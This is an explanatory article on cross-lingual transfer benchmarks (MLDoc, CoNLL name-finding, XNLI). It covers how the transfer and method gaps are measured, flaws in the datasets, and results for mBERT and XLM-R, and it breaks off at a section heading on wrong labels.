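# Cross-lingual transfer benchmarks: what MLDoc, CoNLL and XNLI measure, and why gaps between methods change with difficulty

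## Training in one language and testing in others

Cross-lingual transfer means using training material in one language to build a system that does the same task in another. A cross-lingual transfer benchmark measures how well this works by supplying labelled training examples in a source language, nearly always English, and labelled test examples in several target languages. The tasks range from sorting news stories by topic (MLDoc) and finding names in text (the CoNLL tasks of 2002 and 2003) to judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI). Researchers use these benchmarks to compare methods, and many expect methods to differ more on harder tasks. Whether they do depends partly on which of two gaps is meant.

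### Why the labels are in English

A labelled example is a piece of text together with the right answer, and somebody has to write or check each one. By 2018 English had nearly a million labelled sentence pairs for the inference task alone. In *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) thought it nearly impossible to repeat that labelling in every language a large international product has to handle.

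Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, counted the datasets that two large catalogues listed for each language, and used Wikipedia pages to measure raw, unlabelled text. They found almost no datasets or raw text for 2,191 languages, 88% of those they sorted. Seven languages, including English, Spanish, German and Japanese, had plenty of both. Transfer is most promising for languages in between, such as Indonesian and Hebrew, which have a good deal of raw text but few labels. A model can learn the language from the raw text and the task from English. Without raw text, it has little from which to learn the language.

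The imbalance has lasted. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) analysed the datasets hosted in December 2025 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. English accounted for 57% of the text by volume but 18% of the world's speakers. That count mixes labelled sets with raw text, so it is only indirect evidence about labels. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked only at labelled test sets and found that English was still the most common language, even though they had left out sets purely in English.

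English is therefore the source language mostly for convenience. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *XTREME*, a suite of nine such tasks, concede that English is often not the best language to transfer from. But many tasks have training data only in English, and with a single source language researchers need to train each model only once.

### From English training to a German test

Suppose somebody wants a system that judges German sentence pairs. One German pair in XNLI reads, in translation, "During the Depression it was the poorest area, close to starvation" and "The Great Depression lasted more than ten years". The right answer is "neutral", because the first sentence neither implies the second nor rules it out. (The other two possible answers are "entailment" and "contradiction".)

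Zero-shot transfer gets to a German score like this:

1. Take an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), which already covers both English and German.
2. Train it, or a small classifier on top of it, on the 392,702 labelled English pairs.
3. Try several settings, score each on 2,490 further English pairs (the development set), and keep the best.
4. Run the chosen model on the 5,010 German test pairs and count the share it gets right.

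The "zero" in "zero-shot" is the number of labelled German examples used in steps 1 to 3. If a few are used, the procedure is few-shot transfer.

A classifier trained in one language can work in others because its only input is the encoder's vectors. If the encoder puts a German sentence close to its English translation, the boundaries the classifier learned between "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" hold for German too, but good English training doesn't help if the two are far apart.

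How the model is chosen in step 3 affects the scores. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of choosing a model using labelled development data in the target languages. Choosing a separate model for each language gave an average XNLI accuracy of 71.3%, and choosing one model for all of them gave 70.7%. They admitted that using this data is "not fully zero-shot", but argued that real projects usually have a few labelled examples to check against. Hu and colleagues recommend using only English development data.

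The stricter rule also has a drawback. Wu (2022), in *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, found that zero-shot scores vary much more in the target languages than in the source language. Wu's explanation is that many settings of the network's weights fit the English data about equally well, but only some of them also fit German, and the English scores don't show which. A lead of about one point in German, from one training run per model, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

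Researchers still use this set-up to test new encoders. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), for example, presents a small encoder for 46 languages, and its tests include zero-shot transfer on XTREME.

### Kinds of model

The oldest kind still in the comparisons is cross-lingual word embeddings. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, which a model learns from the words that tend to appear near it. English and German embeddings that come from separate training have unrelated coordinates, so the vector for "dog" gives no hint of where "Hund" lies. The two clouds of points do tend to have similar shapes, though. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2017), in *A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models*, describe how mapping methods exploit this. They take $n$ source words with known translations and look for a matrix $W$ that carries each source vector $x_i^s$ close to the vector $x_i^t$ of its translation,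 for instance by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W x_i^s - x_i^t \rVert^2 .$$

The same matrix then maps every other word. The fit tends to be worse between distantly related languages. The simplest way to represent a sentence is to average its word vectors. This loses word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector.

*Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (Artetxe and Schwenk, 2018) describes LASER, an encoder that works on whole sentences. Artetxe and Schwenk trained it on 223 million pairs of translated sentences. The encoder compresses a sentence in any of 93 languages into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a second network, the decoder, has to produce an English or Spanish translation from that vector alone. A German sentence and its French counterpart must lead to the same English output, so training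 pushes their vectors together. Artetxe and Schwenk then discarded the decoder, froze the encoder, and trained only a small classifier on its output.

mBERT, or multilingual BERT, dates from November 2018 and uses no translations at all. Its training consists of hiding pieces of words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages and predicting them from the surrounding text. The vector for a word depends on its sentence, so "bank" gets a different one beside a river than beside a loan. For a particular task, researchers add a classification layer and continue training the whole network on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. It surprised people that the languages lined up without a dictionary or a single translated pair. In Wu's experiments the most important cause was that all the languages share one set of weights.

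XLM-R is trained the same way on a larger scale, with 550 million parameters and more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. It was long the standard model for these benchmarks. In a model of fixed size, going from 7 languages to 100 lowered average XNLI accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7%, because the languages share the same capacity, and a bigger model reduces this loss.

Some researchers use "zero-shot" more strictly, excluding methods trained on dictionaries or translated text as well as those trained on labels in the target language. Under this definition, mBERT and XLM-R still count as zero-shot, but LASER and dictionary-based word embeddings do not.

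Large language models now usually do a task from a written instruction, called a prompt, and "zero-shot" has a different meaning for them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term for a prompt that contains an instruction but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt typically contains 10 to 100 examples. Because this definition doesn't involve language, a chatbot can be zero-shot in German even if its training data included thousands of labelled German pairs. In cross-lingual transfer, an mBERT trained on 392,702 English pairs is zero-shot in German because it was given no labelled German pairs. A prompted model often has no identifiable source language either, since outsiders seldom know which tasks it was trained on in which languages. The gap between its English and German scores still shows how uneven its performance is, but may have little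 to do with transfer.

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* that a prompted model whose training data included an English test set may score too well on translations of that set. Encoders also remain competitive at small sizes. In *mmBERT* (2025), a fine-tuned 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 69.0 on XNLI, well below even the small version of the mmBERT encoder.

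### Translating instead of transferring

Machine translation allows transfer without a shared vector space. In translate-train, researchers translate the English training examples into German, keep their labels, and train a model on the result. In translate-test, they use the English model unchanged and translate each German test item into English.

Conneau and colleagues describe the drawbacks of both methods in the XNLI paper. Translate-train requires training and maintaining a separate classifier for every language, while translate-test requires a translation every time anyone uses the system. Both depend on the quality of the translator, which tends to be poor for the languages that lack data. A later variant, translate-train-all, avoids the need for separate classifiers by training one multilingual model on all the translated training sets. Translation also makes it harder to train models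 for tasks that label individual words. If the English training data mark words four to six as the name of a company, a person or program has to find that name again in the German sentence.

Translation can help a great deal, but the benefit depends on the encoder. Hu and colleagues report an average XNLI accuracy of 65.4% for mBERT with zero-shot transfer and 74.6% with translate-train. The thesis *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that, on tasks that label words, the large XLM-R did best with zero-shot transfer in every language tested. On one of those tasks, the smaller XLM-R did better in German and Italian with translated training data. Artetxe and Schwenk object to ranking zero-shot and translation-based approaches together, because a translate-test score measures a translation system plus an English model rather than a multilingual encoder.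 The combined ranking is still what matters to someone who only needs answers in German.

### Two gaps that can disagree

Write $S(M,\ell)$ for the score of model $M$ in language $\ell$, $s$ for the source language and $T$ for the set of target languages. The transfer gap belongs to one model:

$$G(M) = S(M,s) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} S(M,t).$$

The method gap belongs to two models, on the same test in the same language (or averaged over the same languages):

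$$D(A,B;\ell) = S(A,\ell) - S(B,\ell).$$

Some invented scores show how far apart the two can be.

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 74 | 8 |
| Average of target languages | 65 | 70 | −5 |
| Transfer gap | 17 | 4 | 13 |

A is better than B in English by 8 points. B transfers better and is also the better choice in the target languages, where it leads by 5 points. The bottom right-hand figure is the difference between the two models' transfer gaps, which always equals the method gap in the source language minus the method gap in the target languages, here 8 − (−5) = 13.

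In the XNLI figures that Artetxe and Schwenk give, mBERT is 7.5 points ahead of LASER in English (81.4% against 73.9%) but 2.1 points behind it in German (70.5% against 72.6%).

A small transfer gap indicates good transfer only if the target-language scores are also high. A model that picks one of XNLI's three answers at random scores about 33% in every language, so its transfer gap is about zero.

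Harder tasks are expected to separate methods more, and the gap between methods does vary a good deal from task to task. In the XLM-R paper, Conneau and colleagues report that XLM-R beats mBERT by 14.6 points of average accuracy on XNLI but by only 2.4 points on finding names. Difficulty may not be the reason, because the two tasks also differ in their languages, in what a model has to transfer between languages, and in how they are scored. XNLI uses accuracy, while name-finding uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds).

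### Parallel test sets

The transfer gap compares scores on two tests, so it is only as reliable as the match between them. A parallel test set contains the same items in every language. For XNLI, professional translators turned 7,500 English pairs into 14 other languages, for a total of 112,500 pairs, and each translation kept its English label. If a model scores lower on the German version, harder subject matter is not the reason. Researchers can also compare a model's answers to the same item across languages. Hu and colleagues found that, of the XNLI development items mBERT gets right in English, it gets an average of 71.8% right in another language.

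MLDoc and the CoNLL tasks use news text that journalists wrote separately in each language, so their test sets are not parallel. If the German stories were 5 points easier to classify than the English ones, and a model lost 5 points through imperfect transfer, its measured transfer gap would be zero and would hide the loss. For this reason, Hu and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages on tasks whose test sets differ. The mismatch does not affect the gap between methods in the same way, because both models are tested on the same German stories.

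Parallel sets also have a weakness, because their text is translated and its content is still what the English authors chose to write about. Wu and colleagues compared benchmark scores with people's judgments of language models. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for a benchmark made from local material, and 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated ones.

Estimates of how common translation is differ because reviews select different benchmarks and count them differently. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 recent benchmarks and found that 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was written in the language itself, and the rest was partly adapted. They count each language of each dataset separately, so one English set translated into thirty languages counts thirty times. Wu and colleagues count papers, and they found no translation in 61.4% of the 2021 to 2024 benchmarks they reviewed.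 Most benchmarks can therefore be native even if a few widely translated ones provide much of the language coverage.

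## MLDoc: sorting news stories by topic

MLDoc, the Multilingual Document Classification Corpus, is a collection of news stories in eight languages, with each story labeled with one of four topics. Schwenk and Li designed it to test cross-lingual transfer and presented it in *A Corpus for Multilingual Document Classification in Eight Languages* (2018).

MLDoc's stories come from the archives of the Reuters news agency, mainly Reuters Corpus Volume 2, which holds about 487,000 stories from 1996 and 1997 in thirteen languages. English isn't one of them, so MLDoc's English stories presumably come from Reuters' separate English collection. Local reporters wrote the Volume 2 stories, so they aren't translations of one another. Reuters sorted them by hand into four broad topics: companies and industry, economics, government and society, and markets.

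MLDoc covers English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. Each language has training sets of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 stories, except that the largest set has only 9,458 stories in Spanish and 5,216 in Russian. Each also has a development set of 1,000 stories and a test set of 4,000. The Reuters licence prevented Schwenk and Li from distributing the stories, so they published a program that extracts them from the full collection.

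### The fault in the older test

Researchers had been using Reuters stories to test transfer since 2012, when Klementiev and colleagues picked out a set in English and German. Mogadala and Rettinger added French and Spanish in 2016. Schwenk and Li found that the mix of topics in these test sets differed a great deal between languages:

| Topic in the older test sets | English | German | French | Spanish |
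|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 46.6% | 46.8% | 12.8% | 66.8% |
| Government and society | 33.0% | 40.6% | 60.8% | 9.1% |
| Economics | 18.6% | 11.9% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Companies | 1.5% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 14.8% |

These shares alone can change a score substantially. A classifier that never predicts "companies" loses at most 0.6 points in German but 21.4 in French, however well it handles French. One that predicts "markets" for every story scores 46.8% in German, 66.8% in Spanish and 12.8% in French.

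Published accuracies were above 90% between English and German, below 80% between English and French, and below 70% between English and Spanish. Schwenk and Li think the share of stories in each topic is a likely cause of these differences, and those shares are similar in English and German. The higher accuracy for German therefore may not mean that the methods transfer best to German. Schwenk and Li accept that uneven topics are normal in practice, but argue that they shift attention from transfer to tricks for handling the imbalance.

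MLDoc was designed to have the same number of stories for each of its four topics in every language. With equal shares, a classifier that always picks the same topic scores 25% in every language.

### Three protocols

Schwenk and Li defined three ways of using the data, which differ in the labels that a researcher may use before the test. For a test in German they work like this:

- **Zero-shot:** train on English stories and choose the model on the English development set.
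- **Targeted:** train on English stories but choose the model on the German development set.
- **Joint:** train on a mixture of languages that includes German, and choose the model on a similar mixture. To keep the comparison fair, the training set still has 1,000 stories, 200 from each of five languages.

Choosing a classifier's settings on English data instead of data in the target language can change its score considerably. Schwenk and Li used a sentence encoder trained on translated proceedings of the European Parliament, and trained a small classifier on its vectors for 1,000 English stories. The classifier scored 71.8% in German when they chose its settings on English data, and 81.2% when they chose them on German data. The encoder, training stories and test stories were the same both times, so the difference comes from model selection alone. Wu later found the same problem in fine-tuned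 encoders.

The targeted protocol, though, uses 1,000 labelled German stories, as many as the whole training set contains, and somebody who has those could train on them instead. With German stories for both training and model selection, the same encoder reached 92.0%. Even joint training, with only 200 German stories in the training set, gave 88.0%. At least for this encoder, German labels helped more in training than in model selection.

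The other baseline fed cross-lingual word embeddings into a small network that processed a few neighbouring words at a time. The table shows the accuracy of both methods after training on 1,000 English stories.

| | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, zero-shot | 92.2 | 81.2 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 69.4 |
| Sentence encoder, zero-shot | 88.4 | 71.8 | 66.7 | 72.8 | 60.7 |
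| Sentence encoder, targeted | 88.4 | 81.2 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 62.4 |

Under the zero-shot protocol, word embeddings score 9.4 points higher than the sentence encoder in German. The encoder matches their score if its settings are chosen on German data, but that isn't a fair comparison, because Schwenk and Li don't report scores for word embeddings with settings chosen the same way, and those might be higher too.

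Outside these five languages, the word embeddings scored 74.7% in Chinese, 67.6% in Japanese and 60.8% in Russian. Their transfer gap over all seven target languages is 21 points. The distance between languages doesn't fully explain the gap, since the embeddings scored higher in Chinese than in French and Spanish. The direction of transfer also matters, as the same method scored only 56.0% in English after training on German.

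### How far keywords go

A few words are often enough to identify a news story's topic. In the invented story "Wheat futures closed higher on Tuesday. Traders said dry weather had damaged the crop," the words "futures" and "traders" show that the topic is markets. The topic would still be clear if the words were shuffled, and changing "higher" to "lower" would reverse the news without changing the topic. To classify a German version correctly, a classifier trained in English mostly needs the German words for "futures" and "traders" to have vectors near the English ones. Cross-lingual word embeddings provide this, which probably helps explain why they do so well on MLDoc.

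Some stories are harder to classify. "Shares in the shipbuilder Nordwerft fell 6% after it cut 900 jobs and replaced its chief executive" has words that suggest markets and words that suggest companies. Understanding the sentence perfectly isn't enough to choose the right label, because that depends on how Reuters separated the two topics.

The scores of simple classifiers give an idea of how many MLDoc stories are easy to sort. In *Evaluating Transformer-Based Multilingual Text Classification*, Groenwold, Honnavalli and colleagues (2020) trained and tested several such classifiers separately in each MLDoc language. One was naive Bayes, which normally uses only word counts and treats each word as separate evidence. With 1,000 training stories, it scored 90.2% in English, 92.0% in German and 92.5% in Spanish. Its English score is 2 points below that of Schwenk and Li's word embeddings and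 slightly above that of their sentence encoder.

Naive Bayes did much worse in Chinese (72.7%) and Japanese (73.6%), probably because these languages are written without spaces and standard tools fail to separate the words. The topics don't seem much harder to classify in these languages, since Schwenk and Li's word embeddings scored over 85% in both when trained and tested in the same language.

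A word-counting classifier trained on English stories can't sort German ones, because they contain few English words. But once a method has matched up the vocabulary, the rest of the task requires little knowledge of grammar or word order.

### Duplicates, labels and differences in content

*Quality Assessment of the Reuters Vol. 2 Multilingual Corpus* (Eriksson, 2016) reports that 48,665 stories in the collection behind MLDoc, about 10% of the total, are exact copies of other stories. Schwenk and Li mention no step that removes them. If a German training story has a copy in the German test set, a classifier trained on the German stories can memorize its topic, an advantage that a classifier trained on English stories lacks. The copies may therefore exaggerate how far zero-shot transfer falls behind training in the target language.

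Researchers disagree about how much the copies matter. Groenwold and colleagues argue that the copies are spread at random and so don't affect any single language. But in Eriksson's counts, Reuters offices with larger collections had a larger share of copies. Eriksson warned that copies alone could distort a result on the full German collection by 15 points, though the effect on MLDoc's sample could be smaller.

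Some labels are probably wrong too. Eriksson grouped stories with very similar wording and found 48,311 whose tags seemed inconsistent with the rest of their group. This is a rough estimate, and the tags cover regions and industries as well as topics, so it doesn't give an error rate for MLDoc's four labels. It is still a reason not to read much into differences between high scores.

The topics also don't seem to be fully balanced. If all four had equal shares of the test set, accuracy would equal the average recall across topics, where a topic's recall is the share of its stories that the classifier gets right. Groenwold and colleagues report that logistic regression, another of their simple classifiers, had an accuracy of 67.8% on Chinese but an average recall of 56.5%, so the topics in their Chinese test set can't have had equal shares. Reuters may have had too few Chinese stories about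 government and society to balance the set, as they made up only 2.8% of its single-topic Chinese stories.

Even perfect balance would not make the stories comparable. In *Multilingual and cross-lingual document classification*, van der Heijden, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the smaller XLM-R on English stories and got 92.4% in German, 92.1% in French and 89.1% in Chinese, but 71.7% in Russian. When they instead trained it on 64 stories in each of several languages, including Russian but not English, it reached 84.0% in Russian. XLM-R can evidently process Russian text, so the English-trained model probably scored lower because its training data didn't show what Russian stories on each topic look like.

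The authors attribute this to "domain drift", meaning differences in content that would remain even after perfect translation. Eriksson's audit contains likely examples. The largest group of similar Russian stories is 252 reports on the rouble's exchange rate, and some Reuters offices specialised in finance while others also covered sport and local events. Part of the transfer gap on MLDoc therefore comes from differences in what the newsrooms covered.

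### MLDoc today and the tests that followed

Recent papers still use MLDoc, but for purposes other than transfer. *MLZero* (2025), which presents a system of AI agents that build machine-learning models automatically, uses five of the languages as a single multilingual task, with training data in each. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) uses only the Spanish part, to test performance in Spanish, and uses XTREME to test transfer.

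Tamayo and colleagues report scores between 95.1% and 96.1% for four recent encoders, so the test is close to its ceiling and hardly separates them. The smaller XLM-R scores 47.7%, which they attribute to instability. The same model had reached 92% in German without any German labels, so the low score reflects that training run more than the model's ability.

*SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the main successor to MLDoc for topic classification in many languages. It uses sentences that professional translators had already translated into about 200 languages. Four English speakers labelled the English versions, and each label was then applied to every translation. The dataset has 1,004 sentences, each labelled with one of seven topics, in 205 languages and dialects. Because every language has the same sentences, the topic shares are also the same, whereas they differed between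 languages in the older Reuters test. SIB-200 achieves this without balancing the topics.

SIB-200 also has weaknesses. Its text is translated, and each language has only 204 test sentences, so one sentence changes the score by about half a point. The annotators agreed only moderately on topics. For example, two labeled a sentence about the heart pumping blood as science, and two labeled it as health.

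Keywords are much less useful on SIB-200. Trained on the same 701 English sentences, a simple network that used short runs of words scored 59.9%, while XLM-R scored 92.1%. A sentence contains few words, and the one that indicates the topic may never have appeared in training. Both benchmarks test topic classification, but the gap between counting words and using a pretrained encoder is far larger on SIB-200 than on MLDoc.

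The wider range of languages also reveals failures that MLDoc's eight languages could not. After training in English, XLM-R averaged 82.4% on Indo-European languages but 34.8% on the Nilotic languages of East Africa. Adelani and colleagues also trained the simple network on labelled sentences in each Nilotic language, and it averaged 58.6%. But for languages in XLM-R's pretraining data, transfer from English worked about as well as training in the language itself.

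Researchers still test new models on SIB-200, as in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026). *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) uses it to test prompted language models and finds satisfactory scores overall, though Ministral-3 falls behind in Amharic.

*Taxi1500* uses the Bible to cover still more languages, 1,504 in all. Ma, Imani and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers sort 1,077 English verses into six topics, such as faith, sin and violence, and copied the labels to the same verses in other languages. Classifying verses by word counts gave extremely low accuracy. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) reports that most language models with eight billion parameters had trouble reaching 20% with three examples in the prompt.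 Guessing among six topics gives about 17%, so these scores are close to chance and reveal little about which model is better.

MasakhaNEWS is closer to MLDoc, with news in 16 languages, most of them African. According to *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026), the number of topics varies by language, from four in Amharic to seven in Hausa. A lower score in Hausa may therefore only mean there were more topics to choose from.

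A newer approach trains XLM-R on stories labelled by another model, which avoids both transfer from English and human annotation of the training data. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a GPT model labelled news in Slovenian, Croatian, Greek and Catalan, and XLM-R learned from those labels. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) reports that the resulting model had an F1 score of 0.746, averaged over 17 topics.

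## CoNLL-2002 and CoNLL-2003: finding names in text

In the CoNLL tasks, a model has to find the names in a text and decide what kind of name each one is. It does this by labeling every word, whereas on MLDoc it gives each story a single label. CoNLL is the Conference on Natural Language Learning, which runs competitions called shared tasks, where all teams train and test on the same data. The 2002 task covered names in Spanish and Dutch, and the 2003 task covered English and German.

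In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang calls the task "language-independent", meaning that one learning method should work in several languages, given training data in each. Neither the 2002 nor the 2003 competition tested transfer between languages. Twelve systems took part in 2002 and sixteen in 2003, with a separate ranking for each language. The data later became useful for transfer because it uses the same four types of name in all four languages: persons, locations, organisations and a mixed group called miscellaneous. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder give the adjective "Italian" and the event "1000 Lakes Rally" as examples of the mixed group.

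| | Source | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | EFE news agency, May 2000 | 273,037 lines | 53,049 lines |
| Dutch | *De Morgen*, four editions of 2000 | 218,737 lines | 74,189 lines |
| English | Reuters, August 1996 (test data from December) | 203,621 words | 46,435 words |
| German | *Frankfurter Rundschau*, one week of August 1992 | 206,931 words | 51,943 words |

Each line holds one word or punctuation mark, with blank lines between sentences, so the Spanish and Dutch files have slightly fewer words than lines. The English and German training sets are about the same length, but the English set contains 23,499 names and the German set 11,851.

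### Tags and scores

The data files give every word a tag. In the 2002 files, B-PER marks the first word of a person's name, I-PER any further word of that name, and O a word outside all names. LOC, ORG and MISC work the same way. This is called BIO tagging, for "beginning, inside, outside". The 2003 files use B only for the first word of a name that directly follows another name of the same type, and I for all other words in names, so anyone training on one year's data and testing on the other's has to convert the tags first.

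Here is a shortened version of the example sentence from 2002, with the output of an imaginary model that makes one boundary error:

| Word | Correct tag | Model's tag |
|---|---|---|
| Wolff | B-PER | B-PER |
| played | O | O |
| with | O | O |
| Del | B-PER | O |
| Bosque | I-PER | B-PER |
| in | O | O |
| Argentina | B-LOC | B-LOC |

The model gets five of the seven tags right. But most words in a newspaper aren't names, so a model could get most tags right by answering O every time. The CoNLL tasks therefore score whole names, and a name counts only if its type and both of its boundaries are right. The model found three names, and two of them are correct, so its precision $P$ is 2/3. The sentence contains three names, of which the model found two, so its recall $R$ is also 2/3. Entity-level F1 combines them:

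$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3}}{\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2}{3}} = 66.7\%.$$

"Bosque" counts as a wrong answer, and "Del Bosque" counts as a missed name. If the model had tagged no part of "Del Bosque", its precision would have been 2/2 and its F1 80%. A partly correct name therefore lowers F1 more than a missed one. This matters for transfer because a model may detect a foreign name but get its start wrong.

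### mBERT on the CoNLL data

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned mBERT on each of the four languages in turn and tested every resulting model in all four. These are the F1 scores:

| Trained on | English | German | Dutch | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.7 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| German | 73.8 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| Dutch | 65.5 | 65.7 | 89.9 | 72.1 |
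| Spanish | 65.4 | 59.4 | 64.4 | 87.2 |

English transfers about equally well to German, Dutch and Spanish when the English-trained model is compared with a model trained in the target language on the same test set. The English-trained model scores 12.3 points lower in German, 12.5 in Dutch and 13.6 in Spanish. This comparison is fairer than comparing the English-trained model's scores across languages, which gives a transfer gap of 17 points and makes German look like the worst target. The four test sets contain different articles, and German also has the lowest score when training and testing are in the same language.

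Transfer also depends on direction. The score is 77.4 from English to Dutch but only 65.5 from Dutch to English. The English test set may be part of the reason. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, sorted its 231 articles and found that 101 were about sport. They also found that 73 of the 231 had no running text below the headline, only data such as match results and share prices. Training on articles from a Dutch newspaper may not prepare a model well for such data.

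Pires and colleagues also wanted to know whether names transfer simply because they look alike. "Real Madrid" is the same in all four languages, and a model that learned the label in English could reuse it in Spanish. BERT models split rarer words into word pieces, so the researchers measured how many pieces two languages' names share. If $E_{\text{train}}$ is the set of pieces in the training language's names and $E_{\text{eval}}$ the set in the test language's names, then

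$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|E_{\text{train}} \cap E_{\text{eval}}|}{|E_{\text{train}} \cup E_{\text{eval}}|}.$$

They computed this for every pair among 16 languages, using a private Google dataset with the CoNLL name types, and compared mBERT with the original English BERT. The English model's F1 fell as overlap fell, and was near zero between languages with different scripts. mBERT's scores barely depended on overlap, and stayed between 40% and 70% even for pairs that shared almost no pieces. The English model reached 73.3 in German, 84.2 in Dutch and 81.8 in Spanish when fine-tuned in those languages, so its vocabulary wasn't the obstacle. mBERT must therefore be using more than matching spellings to transfer between languages.

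Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, reached a somewhat different conclusion. In four of their five tasks, including name-finding, transfer scores rose with the share of a test set's word pieces that also appear in the English training data. The two results are compatible because Wu and Dredze counted all pieces, not just those in names, and languages that share many pieces with English also tend to resemble it in grammar. Their name-finding test covered only five languages, so Chinese, which is far from the other four, could account for much of the correlation.

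They mainly compared their results with those of the best earlier method, by Xie and colleagues (2018). It translated the English training data word by word, using a dictionary derived from cross-lingual word embeddings, and trained a network on the result.

| | Dutch | Spanish | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, zero-shot | 71.3 | 72.4 | 57.8 | 67.1 |
| mBERT, zero-shot | 77.6 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
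| mBERT, trained in the target language | 90.9 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 87.1 |

mBERT leads by 6.9 points on average, even though Xie and colleagues had chosen their model on labelled data in the target language and Wu and Dredze had used only English. The size of the lead varies a lot, from 2.6 points in Spanish to 11.8 in German. German has the lowest scores, so this could look like a case of a harder test widening the gap between methods. But mBERT finds Dutch easier than Spanish when it has training data in both, and its lead in Dutch is more than twice as large.

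In the same year, Moon, Awasthy and colleagues (2019) trained mBERT on English alone in *Towards Lingua Franca Named Entity Recognition with BERT*. It scored 78.6 in Dutch, while the 2002 winner had scored 77.1 after training on Dutch. It scored lower than the competition winners in Spanish (73.6 against 81.4) and German (69.4 against 72.4). Training on three languages and testing on the fourth helped most in Spanish, raising the score to 77.2.

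They also noticed that when they trained on Dutch, German and Spanish, the English score fell from one pass through the data to the next. They think mBERT's languages start out well aligned and fine-tuning disturbs the alignment. Freezing the lower layers, so that training couldn't change them, raised the English test score from 72.6 to 76.2 at the best setting they report, but slightly lowered the Spanish score.

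### What carries over between languages

Context clues transfer between languages to some extent. A word that follows "played with" probably names a person or a team, and a model can use that clue in both English and Spanish if its vectors for the phrase and its Spanish equivalent are similar.

Capital letters are a less dependable clue. Several systems in the original competitions used them, since a capital in the middle of an English, Dutch or Spanish sentence usually marks a name. But German capitalises every noun, so a model that relied on capitals would mistake many ordinary German nouns for names. In "Der Minister besuchte die Fabrik in Stuttgart" ("The minister visited the factory in Stuttgart"), "Minister", "Fabrik" and "Stuttgart" all have capitals, but only "Stuttgart" is a name.

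The scores give some indirect evidence of this. Compared with the same group's results from training in the target language, the method of Xie and colleagues lost 20 points in German, 15 in Dutch and 14 in Spanish. mBERT lost 12 to 13 points in all three. German capitals may have caused errors in the older method, while mBERT seems to have handled them. But none of these experiments changed only the capitals, so this is just a plausible reading.

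A different script is a bigger obstacle, but its size is hard to establish. On a separate Chinese dataset, Wu and Dredze's mBERT scored 51.9 when trained on English and 93.2 when trained on Chinese. Moon and colleagues found a much smaller loss on OntoNotes, which labels 18 types of name in English, Chinese and Arabic text. Their model scored 65.2 in Chinese after training on English and 72.9 after training on Chinese. Both studies used the same model and the same two languages, so the script can't explain why one loss is 41 points and the other 8. Wu and Dredze's Chinese data came from an unrelated competition, and I expect differences in the texts and annotation rules contributed to the larger loss.

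Arabic did far worse on OntoNotes, scoring 10.7 with English training and 68.7 with Arabic training. Moon and colleagues attribute this to mBERT's vocabulary, which splits an Arabic word into 7.4 pieces on average, compared with 2.3 for Chinese and 1.8 for English. The same pieces work reasonably well when the training data is Arabic, so the splitting seems to harm transfer from English much more than learning from Arabic data.

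Cross-lingual scores depend on whether the data in both languages follow the same annotation rules. The English data labels "Italian" as a miscellaneous name, and the 2003 German data treated such adjectives the same way. According to *NoiseBench* (2024), a 2006 revision of the German labels no longer counts adjectives derived from names as names. The revised test set has 3,051 names instead of 3,673. A model that learned from English to mark "Italian" would lose points under the revised labels for marking similar German adjectives. German scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same version of the labels.

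### Wrong labels

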